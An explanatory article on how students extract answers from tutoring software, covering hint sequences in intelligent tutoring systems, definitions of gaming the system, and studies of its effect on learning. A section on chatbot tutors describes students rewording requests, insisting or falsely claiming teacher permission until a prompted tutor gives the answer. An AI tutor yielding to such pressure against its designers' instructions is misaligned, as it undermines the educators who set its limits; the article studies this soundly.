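# How students get answers out of tutoring software that is built to withhold them

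## How tutoring software gives help and why it holds answers back

Tutoring software gives a student problems and responds as the student works on them. The older kind, the intelligent tutoring system, marks each step of the student's work and gives hints on request. *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, VanLehn's 2006 description of how six such systems behave, dates the technology to the late 1960s. The systems it describes teach subjects including school algebra, college physics and database programming. The newer kind, the chatbot tutor, is a large language model (the technology behind ChatGPT) that developers have instructed or trained to teach through conversation.

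Designers of intelligent tutoring systems and tutoring chatbots usually withhold the answer so that students work it out themselves. Students who would rather be given the answer can click through an intelligent tutoring system's hints until the last one states it, or guess until the software accepts an answer. With a chatbot, they can rephrase the question, insist, or invent a reason why they need to know. How easily these tactics work depends on how the software gives help.

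### One equation in an intelligent tutoring system

Suppose a student has to solve 2 + 3x = 20. The student types one line at a time. Each line is a step, VanLehn's term for an action in the interface that contributes to the solution, so a click on the help button is not a step. A good first line is 3x = 20 − 2, which leads to 3x = 18 and then x = 6. This student instead adds the 2 and the 3 and enters 5x = 20.

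The software marks each line a student enters as right or wrong. Andes, a physics tutor for college students, turns correct steps green and wrong ones red. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, which VanLehn called the most widely used intelligent tutoring system in the world at the time, also flags errors immediately. A student who enters 5x = 20 by mistake learns that it is wrong but not why, and can either try another line or press the help button.

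The button opens a hint sequence, an ordered set of hints for that one step, running from general to specific. VanLehn wrote out a possible sequence of six hints for this mistake. The first asks whether adding 2 and 3 is appropriate, the second points out that the student has read 2 + 3x as (2 + 3)x, and the third explains that multiplication takes precedence over addition. The fourth tells the student to isolate x next by removing the expression around it, and the fifth says to subtract 2 from both sides. The sixth tells the student to enter 3x = 20 − 2. A hint that states the answer to the step, as this one does, is called the bottom-out hint.

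VanLehn made up this sequence as an illustration, but real hint sequences are similar. A standard pattern is to point, then teach, then bottom out. If a student in Andes has to draw the acceleration of a descending elevator, the software might first point out that the elevator is slowing down. Next it might teach the principle that a slowing object accelerates in the direction opposite to its velocity, and apply that principle to the elevator. The last hint, called the bottom-out hint, tells the student to draw the arrow straight up.

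Authors prepare all of this in advance. They write text templates, and the software fills in details of the problem ("the elevator", "3x"). The first three algebra hints are possible only because an author foresaw the mistake and wrote a way to recognise it. If the software can tell only that a line is wrong, the student gets only the last three hints.

Students can move through the hints with little effort. In the usual layout, which LearnLab's *Hint sequence* describes (LearnLab is a research centre for the science of learning), each hint appears with a button for a more specific hint and a button that returns the student to the problem. Often a third button goes back to the previous hint. If a student closes the hints, tries a step, fails and asks again, the software opens at the first hint the student has not yet seen, so repeated requests lead to the last hint.

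### Why the last hint gives the answer

Tutoring software that withholds answers still gives the answer in its last hint, called the bottom-out hint, so that students don't stay stuck. VanLehn argues that a tutor which marks steps also has to offer hints about the next one, since students who see only that they are wrong "often guess repeatedly then give up in frustration." He says a hint should maximise learning, keep frustration under control and allow the student to finish the problem. General hints help with learning, but only the bottom-out hint can guarantee that the student finishes, because a student who does not understand "isolate x" may not understand "subtract 2 from both sides" either. In systems that assign problems in a fixed order, a student who stayed stuck could not move on to an easier problem.

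A bottom-out hint also gives away only one step. After entering 3x = 20 − 2, the student still has to work out that x = 6, and may do so easily if the only trouble was with the order of operations.

The software does not check that students have read one hint before it shows them the next. LearnLab's *Clicking through hints* describes students who press the button too fast to read, stop at the bottom-out hint, study it for a while and enter what it says. This is one form of help abuse, which also includes asking for hints that are not needed. *The Help Tutor*, by Roll, Aleven and McLaren, cites an analysis of one set of log files in which 30% of students' actions were rapid consecutive help requests of this kind. If the software marks each line red or green at once, students can also guess systematically, entering one line after another until one turns green. Researchers count both behaviours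 as gaming the system, which means trying to succeed by exploiting properties of the software instead of learning the material.

Students can misuse immediate marks and the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer, but both features are there to help students who use them as intended. Immediate marks keep a student from carrying a mistake through to the end of the problem, and the bottom-out hint keeps a student from giving up. VanLehn doubted that any service could be made impossible to misuse, and he did not think the problem was limited to software. As a volunteer tutor in college, he had sometimes suspected his students of playing dumb to get a solution out of him.

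### The assistance dilemma

The hint sequence reflects a more general problem that Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called the assistance dilemma in a 2007 review of experiments with Cognitive Tutors, the family of software that includes the algebra tutor. Students can get stuck with too little help, but too much help does their work for them. Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, still treat this as the central difficulty in writing hints, because a hint has to give enough information to be useful without removing the effort that produces understanding.

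Being moderate with help doesn't resolve the dilemma, because the right amount differs between students who have typed the same thing. Suppose two students wrongly add 2 and 3 and enter 5x = 20, so the software receives the same wrong line from both. One knows the order of operations and was careless. For that student, even the first hint may be more help than needed, since the red mark would have been enough. The other never learned the rule and will get nothing from being asked whether adding 2 and 3 is appropriate.

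LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* connects the problem to a long debate in education between advocates of direct instruction, who favour more help, and advocates of discovery, who favour less. It proposes that researchers specify the ways help can vary and estimate the best level for a given learning goal and what the student already knows, rather than ask which side is right. This approach seems better but demanding, because the software then needs a good estimate of what each student knows.

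Before acting, a system called DT Tutor compares its options, such as giving a particular hint or staying silent. For each action a, it predicts the states s in which the student might end up (having learned something, being frustrated, entering the next step correctly) and the probability of each. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, the sum over all s of P(s | a) × U(s), where U(s) is the value the designers place on that state. The designers therefore have to decide, in numbers, how much learning is worth how much frustration. VanLehn considered the approach sound but thought it needed a lot of data, since the probabilities have to come from records of real students.

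A simpler method chooses the starting hint based on how far through the hints the student had to go last time, so the tutor needs no other model of the student. VanLehn gives the example of a tutor with five hints per step that starts at the second. If the student needs the fourth hint to get the step right, the next sequence starts at the third; if the second hint is enough, the next sequence starts at the first.

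Many systems, including Andes, give a hint when the student asks for one. This approach is simple to build and easy to explain to a class. However, it leaves students to decide how much help is enough, and they may have their own reasons for deciding badly.

### Instrumental and executive help-seeking

The psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall drew the standard distinction between those reasons in 1981, writing about children who ask teachers and classmates for help. As *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning* (Nelson-Le Gall, 1985) restates it, students seeking executive help intend to have somebody else solve the problem, so they want ready-made solutions. Students seeking instrumental help want only the amount and type of help that lets them solve the problem themselves, such as hints and explanations.

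The definitions depend on what the student intends, but a help button records only that someone pressed it. Two students may press the same buttons in the same order, reach "enter 3x = 20 − 2" and copy the line, but one then moves on while the other works out where the 5 went wrong. A request for the answer isn't always a bad sign, either. Nelson-Le Gall allowed that some problems "undoubtedly call for executive help-seeking". She worried about continued reliance on more help than the student needs, which she thought could hold back independent mastery and even induce dependency.

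Nelson-Le Gall's larger purpose was to defend asking for help. Earlier researchers had often treated it as a sign of immaturity or incompetence and had studied how it hurt people's self-esteem, whereas she asked how learners are harmed by not asking. Software that withholds answers more strictly also withholds them from students whose requests are sensible. VanLehn lists help refusal alongside help abuse as a known problem with hint buttons, since some students enter a long series of wrong steps and never press the button. The students who most need help may also struggle to judge what to ask for because, as Nelson-Le Gall points out, asking well requires knowing enough to recognise what one does not know.

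### The same equation in a chatbot tutor

Suppose the student types 2 + 3x = 20 into a chat window, adds "I got 5x = 20" and asks what comes next. A general-purpose chatbot with no special instructions will probably explain the mistake, subtract 2, divide by 3 and give the answer, x = 6, all in one reply. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behaviour to developers training the models to be helpful by responding directly to what the user asks. That aim conflicts with scaffolding, which is graduated support, such as questions and partial hints, that leaves the key step to the student.

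A chatbot tutor ordinarily has no preset sequence of hints. Tithi and colleagues describe language models as composing hints directly from the problem statement and the student's current attempt, without needing a stored solution or records of earlier students. Such a tutor can therefore help with problems nobody prepared it for, but its hints are less reliable. Tithi and colleagues report a 2025 test on logic proofs in which 75% of the generated hints were accurate, though newer models may well do better. Greater accuracy alone would not solve the problem of withholding answers. Without a fixed order of hints, there is no fixed point where hinting ends and answering begins, so how much the model reveals is determined anew in each reply.

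Designers can give tutors that use language models some of the structure of older intelligent tutoring systems. *Navigating the Landscape of Hint Generation Research* (Jangra, Mozafari and colleagues, 2024) describes MWPTutor, a tutor for middle-school word problems. It uses a language model to break solutions into single arithmetic operations, matches the student's work against them, and asks a question about the next operation. The hints therefore follow a known path through the problem.

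More often, withholding depends on the model's own behaviour, which designers can shape in two ways. The first is prompting. The designer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the student's messages. It might tell the model to ask guiding questions and never state the solution, and it may include a few sample exchanges for the model to imitate. Prompting is quick and cheap, and a teacher can do it without access to the model's internals. But it doesn't change the underlying model, which has been trained to tend to answer. The model receives both the instruction to withhold the answer and the student's demand for it as text in the same conversation, and has to respond to both.

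The second way is training, which changes the model itself. Neagu and colleagues mention two versions. In fine-tuning, developers continue the model's training on examples of good tutoring. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the kinds of reply that people judge to be better. A model trained in this way should tend to guide students even when no prompt tells it to, and developers can also add a system prompt. But neither training nor a prompt can guarantee that a chatbot tutor will withhold an answer, whereas in an intelligent tutoring system, program code determines when "enter 3x = 20 − 2" appears on the screen.

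The two kinds of software also differ in what a student can do with them. In the algebra tutor, the student can enter a step, ask for a hint, move through the hint sequence or close it. With so few actions available, a designer can address each possible abuse separately, for instance by delaying the bottom-out hint. In a chat box, the student can type any request. They can ask for the answer outright, claim that the teacher has allowed it, propose x = 6 and ask whether that is right, or request a worked example with the same numbers. A rule against one of these requests doesn't block the others. A successful request also gets the student more, since a single reply can contain the whole solution, while a bottom-out hint contains one line.

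Asking software for help is also easier than asking a person. Nelson-Le Gall described students who avoid asking because their teacher and classmates may see the request itself as failure. Neagu and colleagues argue that students can ignore a chatbot's guidance with no apparent social consequences, such as seeming rude. They trace one such chat turn by turn, with a tutor whose designers had prompted it to guide university students through science and engineering problems. The tutor kept asking questions and giving hints until the student explicitly demanded the answer, and then it gave the answer.

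## What counts as gaming the system

The student in that exchange got the answer by demanding it. Whether this counts as gaming the system depends on the term's definition. Researchers adopted the term well before chatbots to describe how students behaved in classrooms where the software had a hint button.

### Baker's definition

In *Gaming the System*, a look back at eight years of research, Ryan Baker defines gaming as trying to succeed at a learning task by "systematically taking advantage of properties and regularities" of the system, without thinking about the material. Baker traces the first report of this behaviour to 1973, when Tait, Hartley and Anderson described it among students taking computer lessons by teletype. Later researchers named particular forms of it, such as hint abuse. Some called all of it "sleazing", a high-school student's word that was too pejorative to catch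 on in print. Baker held a contest for a better term, and a colleague, Desney Tan, won with "gaming the system". The new term helped researchers see clicking through hints and guessing as forms of one strategy, which students could also use on software without a hint button.

In this definition, the student's aim is to succeed, which in a tutoring system means getting correct answers and advancing through the curriculum. A student who opens hints out of boredom, with no interest in finishing the problem, isn't gaming. Students who succeed in this sense don't always get credit for knowing the material. Many Cognitive Tutors use mastery learning, in which the software credits a student with a skill only for steps that are right on the first try, and keeps assigning problems until the student has shown the skill. But the software eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, and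 teachers sometimes move a slow student on to keep the class together. A patient student can therefore get through a lesson without learning it.

Students game the system by exploiting some regular feature of the software. The algebra tutor has two they can use: the hint sequence always ends with the answer, and the software marks every entry immediately. The word "systematically" excludes a student who makes one lucky guess, since that student has not exploited anything.

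Students who game the system don't think about the material. LearnLab's *Baker Choices in LE Space* contrasts "shallow" strategies, including help abuse, with "deep" ones, including asking for help and thinking about it carefully. A request for a hint can therefore belong to either group, and nobody can see directly whether a student is thinking, so this last part of the definition is the hardest to apply.

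In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues used a definition of gaming that an observer could apply from across a room. They studied 70 students, aged about 12 to 14, who were learning to draw scatterplots with a Cognitive Tutor. Two observers watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, out of the corner of the eye so the student wouldn't notice, and sorted what they saw into one of six categories. They recorded gaming if the student made several rapid, systematic wrong entries or help requests in that time. Over 563 observations, gaming took up 3% of students' time, and the observers saw 24% of the students do it at least once.

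This version of the definition uses speed as a sign that a student isn't thinking. That is reasonable when a student enters five answers in 20 seconds, but it misses a student who looks out of the window between hint requests instead of thinking about the hint.

### Help abuse and systematic guessing

The observers' category covers two patterns of clicks. The first is clicking through hints. For 2 + 3x = 20, the log would show six hint requests in quick succession, a pause at the bottom-out hint (the last one, which gives the answer), and then the entry 3x = 20 − 2.

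Help abuse includes any request for a hint that the student doesn't need. A student who could have done the step but asks for one hint and reads it slowly has therefore abused help, though Baker's observers would not have recorded this as gaming. Baker treats help abuse as a form of gaming, but that description fits students who rush through hints much better than those who read them slowly.

Systematic guessing exploits the software's marking of answers as right or wrong, instead of its hints. Baker and colleagues give the examples of entering 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, or clicking every checkbox in a multiple-choice question, until the software accepts an answer. In the last line of the equation, a student could enter x = 1, then x = 2, and reach the correct x = 6 on the sixth attempt without reading the problem. The method works best where there are few possible answers. Guessing the line 3x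 = 20 − 2 would be slow because it is a whole expression, so a student who wants that line without working for it has more reason to use the hints.

### Cheating, off-task behaviour and help avoidance

Baker and colleagues distinguish gaming, which generally uses a loophole, from cheating, which directly breaks a rule. Their example is the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Most people accept test-preparation companies teaching students to guess better by studying how the questions are built, but they don't accept cheating on the exam. Similarly, no rule in the algebra tutor stops a student from pressing the hint button six times, and the designers meant the button to be used.

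The distinction between gaming and cheating depends on what students have been told, so researchers can't tell the two apart from a log of clicks. Baker reports that when a teacher asked a student to stop gaming, the student typically resumed as soon as the teacher walked away. The clicks were the same as before, but the student was now disobeying an instruction. That looks like both gaming and cheating, which the definition does not rule out.

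Off-task behaviour is harder to separate from gaming, partly because Baker and colleagues first treated gaming as a type of it. They defined off-task behaviour as anything whose primary goal was not to learn from the material, which included gaming as well as chatting and surfing the web. They acknowledged that someone who defined being on task as looking at the screen would count gaming as on-task. Baker dropped the classification after that one paper and writes that he has regretted the paper's title ever since.

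The study's own results are a good reason for the change. How often students gamed was almost uncorrelated with how often they were off task in other ways (r = 0.07, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The eight students who gamed most spent 15% of their time on other off-task behaviour, compared with 14% for students whom the observers never saw gaming. Eight is a small group, but these results give no sign that gaming is simply what distracted students do. Students who gamed more also talked more about the subject with the teacher and classmates (r = 0.37). Baker and colleagues suggest that these students may have been using other people as another source of answers. They also point out that teachers may have gone over to students they saw gaming, in which case the correlation is weak evidence of what the students wanted.

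Help avoidance means not asking for help when it would be useful. It is the opposite of clicking through hints but much closer to systematic guessing, because a student who refuses help and keeps trying also produces a string of wrong entries. Ranganathan found that students using Andes, the physics tutor, often tried to fix errors by guessing repeatedly instead of pressing the hint button, and that this "hint refusal" accounted for a large part of their floundering. Ido Roll, who studied 10th and 11th graders using mathematics tutors, told Education Week (2011) that after one error 25% of students ask for help and 75% try again, and that this pattern persisted even after five or six failed attempts.

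A student who guesses systematically wants the software to pick out the right answer, whereas one who avoids help may be trying to find the mistake. The entries sometimes make the intention clear. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 can hardly be an attempt to fix an error, while a student who changes 5x = 20 to 3x = 20 + 2 has at least noticed that 2 and 3x don't combine. Other students guess because they think they should. *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, by Roll, Aleven and colleagues, lists mistaken rules that students seem to follow, including "If I don't know the answer => I should guess" and the belief that an error is better than a hint. Students who follow those rules may guess often without meaning to exploit the software.

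### A model of good help-seeking

Vincent Aleven, Bruce McLaren, Roll and Kenneth Koedinger modeled how a student should use help in a Cognitive Tutor for geometry, and counted departures from the model as errors. The tutor had hints and a glossary of geometry rules, so a student could try a step, ask for a hint or look up a rule. The table gives the model's main recommendations.

| Student's situation | Recommended action | Example of an error |
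|---|---|---|
| The step is unfamiliar | Ask for a hint | Trying the step without help |
| The step is familiar, but the student is unsure what to do | Search the glossary | Asking for a hint straight away |
| The student has a good idea of what to do | Try the step | Asking for a hint |
| An attempt has failed and the student can't see how to fix it | Ask for a hint | Trying again without help |
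| A hint is on the screen | Read it, then try the step or ask for the next hint | Asking for the next hint before there has been time to read this one |

In every row, the student should also take time to think before acting, so a very fast attempt can be an error even if trying the step was the right choice. The software can't detect whether a step looks familiar to a student, so it uses the tutor's running estimate of the student's skill. The first version had 57 if-then rules, some for good help-seeking and some for poor.

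The group tested the rules on existing records of students' work and classified 72% of all actions as unproductive help-seeking. Later papers cite this figure, which covers more than gaming. It includes clicking through hints, but also going without help that was probably needed and acting too quickly to have thought much. It is a percentage of actions, not students, and some of those actions may have been reasonable. The researchers took the result partly as a sign that the model needed adjusting, which seems right, since a standard that students fail on nearly three actions out of four may well be too strict.

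Help abuse alone is a smaller share. LearnLab's *Help abuse*, citing a 2006 paper by the same group, puts it at 36% of actions in one unit of the geometry tutor, or 14% if a run of rapid hint requests counts as one action. Suppose a student enters the right line immediately on 18 steps, and on each of two others clicks through six hints and copies the answer. Of those 32 actions, 12 are hint requests, so help abuse makes up 38%. If each run of requests counts as one action, the share is 2 out of 22, or 9%. When every request is counted separately, longer hint sequences raise the share even if students abuse help on no more steps.

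When Roll and colleagues used a later version of the model in a classroom study with geometry students, it classified 17% of their actions as errors, down from 72% with the earlier version. The drop isn't evidence that students had become better at seeking help, because the researchers had revised the model, the students were different, and some of them were receiving feedback on their errors as they worked. Students in the later study who made more of these errors improved less from pretest to posttest (r = −0.42), so the revised model was probably detecting something important.

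But the model evaluates how students seek help, not what they do with it. Roll and colleagues note that it can check whether a student spent long enough on a hint, but not how the student processed the information. The word "error" may also be misleading, because some students may depart from the model on purpose. LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* raises the possibility that students already know how to use help well but choose an immediate correct answer over a later benefit. If so, more instruction in how to use hints would not address that choice.

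### Cases where clicks may not be enough

Suppose a student knows how to solve 2 + 3x = 20 but clicks through the hints to avoid the work. Under the help-seeking model, this is an error, because a student with enough skill should try the step. It also fits Baker's definition of gaming, since the student finishes the step by exploiting the hint sequence and doesn't think about the algebra. The clicks are enough to call this gaming, but they don't show whether it matters. Some researchers separate harmful from non-harmful gaming because students like this one have nothing to learn from the step. Telling the two apart depends more on evidence of what the student knows, such as correct first attempts on similar steps, than on evidence of intention. Under mastery learning, the shortcut may not save time, because the student gets no credit for the step and may have to do more problems.

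It is harder to judge a student who rushes to the bottom-out hint and then studies it. Up to the last click, the log is identical to that of a student who only wants something to copy. A pause afterwards is weak evidence of studying, since students who click through hints typically look at the last one for some time. If the student uses the hint as a worked example and works out why subtracting 2 is the right move, this isn't gaming, because Baker's definition requires that such thinking be absent. The help-seeking model would still flag the skipped hints. An observer therefore needs to know what the student meant to do with the hint, or at least how the student does on the next similar step without help.

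Some evidence suggests that some students who click through hints may care about the material. Vaessen, Prins and Jeuring (2013) identified five strategies for using help in an intelligent tutoring system, one of which they labelled "Click through Help". Mastery-avoidance goals, which are concerns about failing to learn or understand something, predicted its use. This is a correlation with students' scores on a measure of goals, so it can't show what any one student was thinking at the time.

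A student may also skip the early hints because they are useless. Hints are written as templates, so a student who has already asked for help on several equations can often predict the first one. The help-seeking model allows a student to move on from an unhelpful hint, but only after enough time to read it, so it may flag someone who recognises the text at a glance. If the student slows down at "subtract 2 from both sides" and then enters the line, that is strong evidence against gaming, because a student who only wanted the answer would have gone one hint further. But if none of the hints before the last makes sense to the student, the log shows the same rush to the end as it would for gaming, and an observer would have to know why the student skipped them to tell the difference.

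A student's messages to a chatbot tutor give more evidence of whether the student is gaming the system. Baker's definition applies to any system that students use for an educational task, so it can cover a student who rewords a question until the chatbot gives the answer. The property the student exploits would be the model's tendency to answer if asked often enough or in the right way. A first plain request for the answer doesn't qualify, even if the designers would have preferred a different question, because the student hasn't yet exploited anything.

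Whether repeated requests count as gaming depends largely on what changes between messages. A student who writes "I don't know what isolate means" and then "do I take the 2 away first?" is rewording because the earlier reply didn't help, and each message contains some thought about the problem. A student who asks for the next line, then asks for it as an example, then falsely claims that the teacher has allowed it, is varying the request without doing any of the work. These messages are good evidence of gaming, and the false claim may amount to cheating too. The case is harder to judge when a student has tried the hints, is still stuck, and writes "please just show me" three times. Nelson-Le Gall accepted that asking for the whole solution is sometimes sensible. Persistence alone can't distinguish this student from one who never meant to try, so the judgement here depends on intention, which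 the conversation may not reveal.

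## Whether gaming makes students learn less

Gaming the system matters to a teacher mainly if it costs students some learning. The argument that it does needs three claims:

1. Students who game learn less than students who do not.
2. Their weaker prior knowledge does not explain the whole gap.
3. Nothing else that sets these students apart explains the rest.

If all three claims are true, gaming must cause part of the gap. Researchers can check the claim about prior knowledge by testing students beforehand, but no single test covers every other way students might differ. For example, students who game may also care less about understanding the mathematics, and might then learn less however they used the hint button.

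### The 2004 classroom study

The 2004 scatterplot study by Baker and colleagues, which found gaming in 3% of 563 brief observations of 70 students, also measured what those students learned. Baker credits Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger with linking help abuse to learning in 2000. The 2004 study also covered guessing and compared gaming with other ways of not working.

The students, in five classes at two suburban schools, watched a slide presentation on scatterplots and took a pre-test. They then used the tutor for two class periods and took a post-test. On each test, they drew a scatterplot from a data set that included variables they should not use, and the researchers scored the steps they got right. Half the students did the two nearly identical test exercises in one order and half in the other, so a difference in difficulty could not be mistaken for learning. The average score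 rose from 40% to 71%.

The table shows how closely each measure went with post-test scores. A negative number means that students with more of that behaviour scored lower.

| Measure | Correlation with post-test score |
|---|---|
| Gaming the system | −0.38 |
| General academic achievement | 0.36 |
| Pre-test score | 0.32 |
| Talking about the subject | −0.24 |
| Talking about other things | −0.19 |
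| Inactivity | −0.08 |
| Solitary off-task behaviour | −0.08 |

Gaming predicted post-test scores about as well as a student's general achievement or earlier knowledge of scatterplots did. Lost time alone does not easily explain this. The time-on-task hypothesis holds that students learn less when they spend less time on the material, so a minute of gaming should reduce learning about as much as a minute of off-topic chatting. Yet students spent 11% of their time chatting and only 3% gaming, and gaming was the only off-task behaviour with a statistically significant relationship to post-test scores.

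The evidence linking gaming to poorer learning is stronger than the evidence that gaming differs from chatting in this respect. In a group of 70 students, correlations of −0.38 for gaming and −0.19 for chatting could easily differ by chance. *The impact of off-task and gaming behaviors on learning* (Cocea, Hershkovitz and Baker, 2009) reports that earlier research had linked both gaming and off-task behaviour to poorer learning.

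### Students who started with the same knowledge

Students who gamed more also tended to score lower on the pre-test (r = −0.27). Their weaker starting knowledge alone might explain their poor post-test scores, and gaming might only have been a sign that they didn't understand the material.

Baker and colleagues checked this in two ways. They first calculated a partial correlation between gaming and post-test scores, which accounts for pre-test scores and general achievement. The correlation fell only from −0.38 to −0.34, so those two measures explain little of the relationship. The calculation leaves out one class, whose teacher had accidentally thrown away the sheet that matched students to their code numbers.

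The researchers then compared students with similarly low pre-test scores. They had seen 17 students gaming and split them at the median frequency, 10% of observations, which left eight in the high-gaming group. None of the eight had scored above 17% on the pre-test, so the researchers compared them with students who had also scored 17% or less but whom they had never seen gaming.

| Group | Students | Average pre-test | Average post-test |
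|---|---|---|---|
| High-gaming | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, pre-test 17% or less | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| Never seen gaming, all | 53 | 49% | 78% |

The students who didn't game went from 7% to 68%, while the high-gaming students went from 8% to 44%. That is a gap of 24 percentage points between groups that started at about the same level. The gap has a p-value of 0.10, meaning that if the two kinds of student learned equally well, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 5 points in the gamers' favour to about 53 points against them. Baker and colleagues roughly treated the result as a reason to suspect that gamers fall behind equally weak classmates, and a group of eight is enough for that. It is too small to establish how far behind gamers fall, or to rule out that they keep up.

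The high-gaming label also rests on few observations. Observers saw gaming in 3% of 563 observations, or about 17, and 17 students were ever seen gaming, so most of them must have been caught only once. The observers watched each student about eight times, for under three minutes in total, and one sighting in eight exceeds the 10% threshold. Some of the eight students in the high-gaming group may be there because the observers happened to watch them less often than the other nine who were seen gaming.

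The gap may still be real. Some students in the comparison group probably gamed when nobody was looking, and counting them as non-gamers is more likely to hide a difference than to create one. The other nine gamers don't seem to have done well either. Their scores, estimated from the averages, started at roughly 15% and finished at roughly 54%, though rounding could move either figure by several points.

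A harder problem is that students who score 7% or 8% on the pre-test can still differ in how fast they learn. One might be good at mathematics but have daydreamed during the slides, while another might not understand what an axis is. The daydreamer would learn faster. The partial correlation is better evidence because it also controls for general achievement and uses most of the students. Prior knowledge probably isn't the whole explanation, although this study alone leaves room for doubt.

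### Learning measured inside the software

Other researchers have measured learning from the tutor's own records, without a separate test. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2010 study by Gong and colleagues in which students who gamed had flat learning parameters. A learning parameter estimates how much a student improves with each chance to practise a skill. Students improve with practice in most tutoring systems, so this result is unusual and suggests that the practice taught these students little or nothing.

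Gaming also distorts the records researchers use to calculate the learning line. The usual models assume that right and wrong answers reflect what a student knows. When a student who already knows the algebra clicks through the hints to save effort, the tutor gives no credit for those steps, and the line stays flat.

Liu and colleagues added simulated gaming to records from 1,709 students in one mathematics tutoring system and 59 in another, then tested how well three kinds of model predicted students' answers. Predictions tended to get worse, especially when the simulated students guessed at random. Some of the flatness in the learning lines could therefore come from the measuring method, although this result doesn't refute them. A separate post-test largely avoids the problem, which is a reason to give weight to the 2004 study despite its small groups.

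Cocea and colleagues used a model-based approach to test whether gaming makes students learn less from the step itself (an immediate effect) or gives them fewer chances to practise over the whole lesson (an aggregate effect). They found that the harm tends to be immediate. A student who copies 3x = 20 − 2 has used up a chance to learn about subtracting from both sides, even though the copying took only a few seconds.

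### Harmful and non-harmful gaming

Researchers distinguish harmful gaming, which is associated with poor learning, from non-harmful gaming, such as clicking through a step the student has already mastered. Baker and colleagues suggested that students may game on exactly the steps they find hardest. If so, a small amount of gaming could do a lot of harm, because it would let students get past the steps they most needed to think through. Chatting with a neighbour when a step gets difficult would do less harm, because the student still has to face the step afterwards.

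The evidence for the split is suggestive. In the scatterplot classes, every high-gaming student had a low pre-test score, so none of them was merely skipping familiar work. This fits the idea that heavy gaming was harmful there, but the study had too few gamers to show what happens to students who game and already know the material. *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples* (Shih, Koedinger and Scheines, 2008) mentions earlier models that tried to separate help abuse that hurts learning from help abuse that does not. If the records show a difference between the two kinds of student, a teacher can step in only with those whose learning suffers.

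However, these labels can't show whether gaming causes students to learn less. If researchers call gaming harmful when the student ends up with a low score, they would find that harmful gamers learn less even if gaming had no effect. A better test would be to classify each step by what the student knew before gaming it, and then check how the student did on the next similar step without help.

### Test scores and college enrolment

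Some researchers have looked for links between gaming and outcomes long after the lesson. San Pedro, Baker and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting College Enrollment from Student Interaction with an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tried to predict college enrolment from the way students had used tutoring software in middle school. San Pedro, Baker and Heffernan later used automated estimates of students' behaviour, emotions and knowledge for a similar purpose in *An Integrated Look at Middle School Engagement and Learning*. Paquette, Baker and colleagues, in *Cross-System Transfer of Machine Learned and Knowledge Engineered Models*, say that research has linked gaming to lower long-term academic attainment, as well as to poor learning in several tutoring systems.

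Because of such links, a middle school might use gaming, alongside other information, as a warning sign that a student is drifting away from mathematics. But the links are weak evidence that gaming itself keeps anyone out of college. San Pedro and colleagues point out that financial resources, family background, career aspirations and academic ability are already known to matter. Any of these might also affect how a 13-year-old uses an algebra tutor. A student who sees no prospect of going to college has less reason to learn to solve equations or to read the hints, and stopping that student from clicking through the hints would not change that prospect.

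The long interval makes the problem worse, because an effect on one scatterplot unit would have to last through years of other lessons and teachers to affect enrolment, while a student's family circumstances might have the same influence throughout. These studies therefore support the claim that gamers do worse more strongly than the claim that gaming is the reason.

### Learning from the bottom-out hint

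Shih and colleagues argued that rushing to the bottom-out hint need not be bad for learning, because the hint can serve as a worked example, a solved problem that a student studies in order to solve others. Research has found that worked examples can teach well, particularly when students explain the solution to themselves. For a student who is stuck and wants an example, clicking through the hints may be the quickest way to get one.

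To test the idea, Shih and colleagues needed to know how long students spent thinking about the last, or bottom-out, hint. A log records only the time between actions, and a student may think about the hint both before and after entering the answer. The researchers therefore estimated thinking time as K + R. K is the student's usual time between seeing the hint and entering the correct answer, minus the time needed to type it. R is how much longer the student takes on the next step than on a step that follows one solved without a bottom-out hint.

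Suppose a student typically enters the answer 9 seconds after seeing the last hint, and typing takes 1 second, so K is 8. The student then spends 7 seconds on the next step, which usually takes 5, so R is 2. The estimate is 8 + 2 = 10 seconds of thinking. The researchers used each student's median times so that one long chat with a neighbour wouldn't distort the result.

They applied the method to records from a geometry tutor. Among 18 students who used the ordinary version, those who spent longer thinking about bottom-out hints improved more (r = 0.48). Total time on the tutor was a much weaker predictor of improvement (r = 0.23). Another 19 students had to justify each correct answer by naming a theorem, which let the researchers measure the later part of the thinking time from the justification step. The correlation with improvement was similar in this group (r = 0.41).

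These results suggest that using the bottom-out hint is not always a waste, but they fall well short of showing that rushing to it is a good way to learn. The estimates include students who read each hint before the last one, and they compare users of the last hint with each other, not with students who managed without it. Careful students may also think longer about hints and learn more for other reasons. Shih and colleagues found almost no correlation between thinking time and pre-test scores, but this does not rule out a difference in ability, because so many students in the ordinary version did badly on the pre-test that it could not have reliably detected one.

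Observers in the 2004 study identified gaming by rapid clicks, so they would have counted students who rushed to the last hint and then learned from it as gaming. If a few of the eight high-gaming students did this, the others must have learned even less than the group's average.

### Which hints help

If the last hint can teach, the earlier hints may be the ones that waste students' time. Goldin and colleagues (2012) estimated how each level of hint affected students' later performance in the tutor. According to Sales and Pane's *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* (2020), the average effect was negative for the first two hints a student requested on a problem but positive for the final one. The effect also varied between students.

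A negative effect could appear even if the hints confused no one, because students ask for hints when they are struggling, and struggling students tend to do worse on the next problem too. Goldin and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for such differences, but no model can adjust for all of them. The positive result for the last hint is interesting because students who need the whole sequence are presumably the most stuck, so this bias should count against that hint the most.

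The finding gives some support for skipping ahead. But Goldin and colleagues estimated an average over everyone who reached the last hint, whether they studied it or copied it, so students who copy it without thinking may not get the same benefit.

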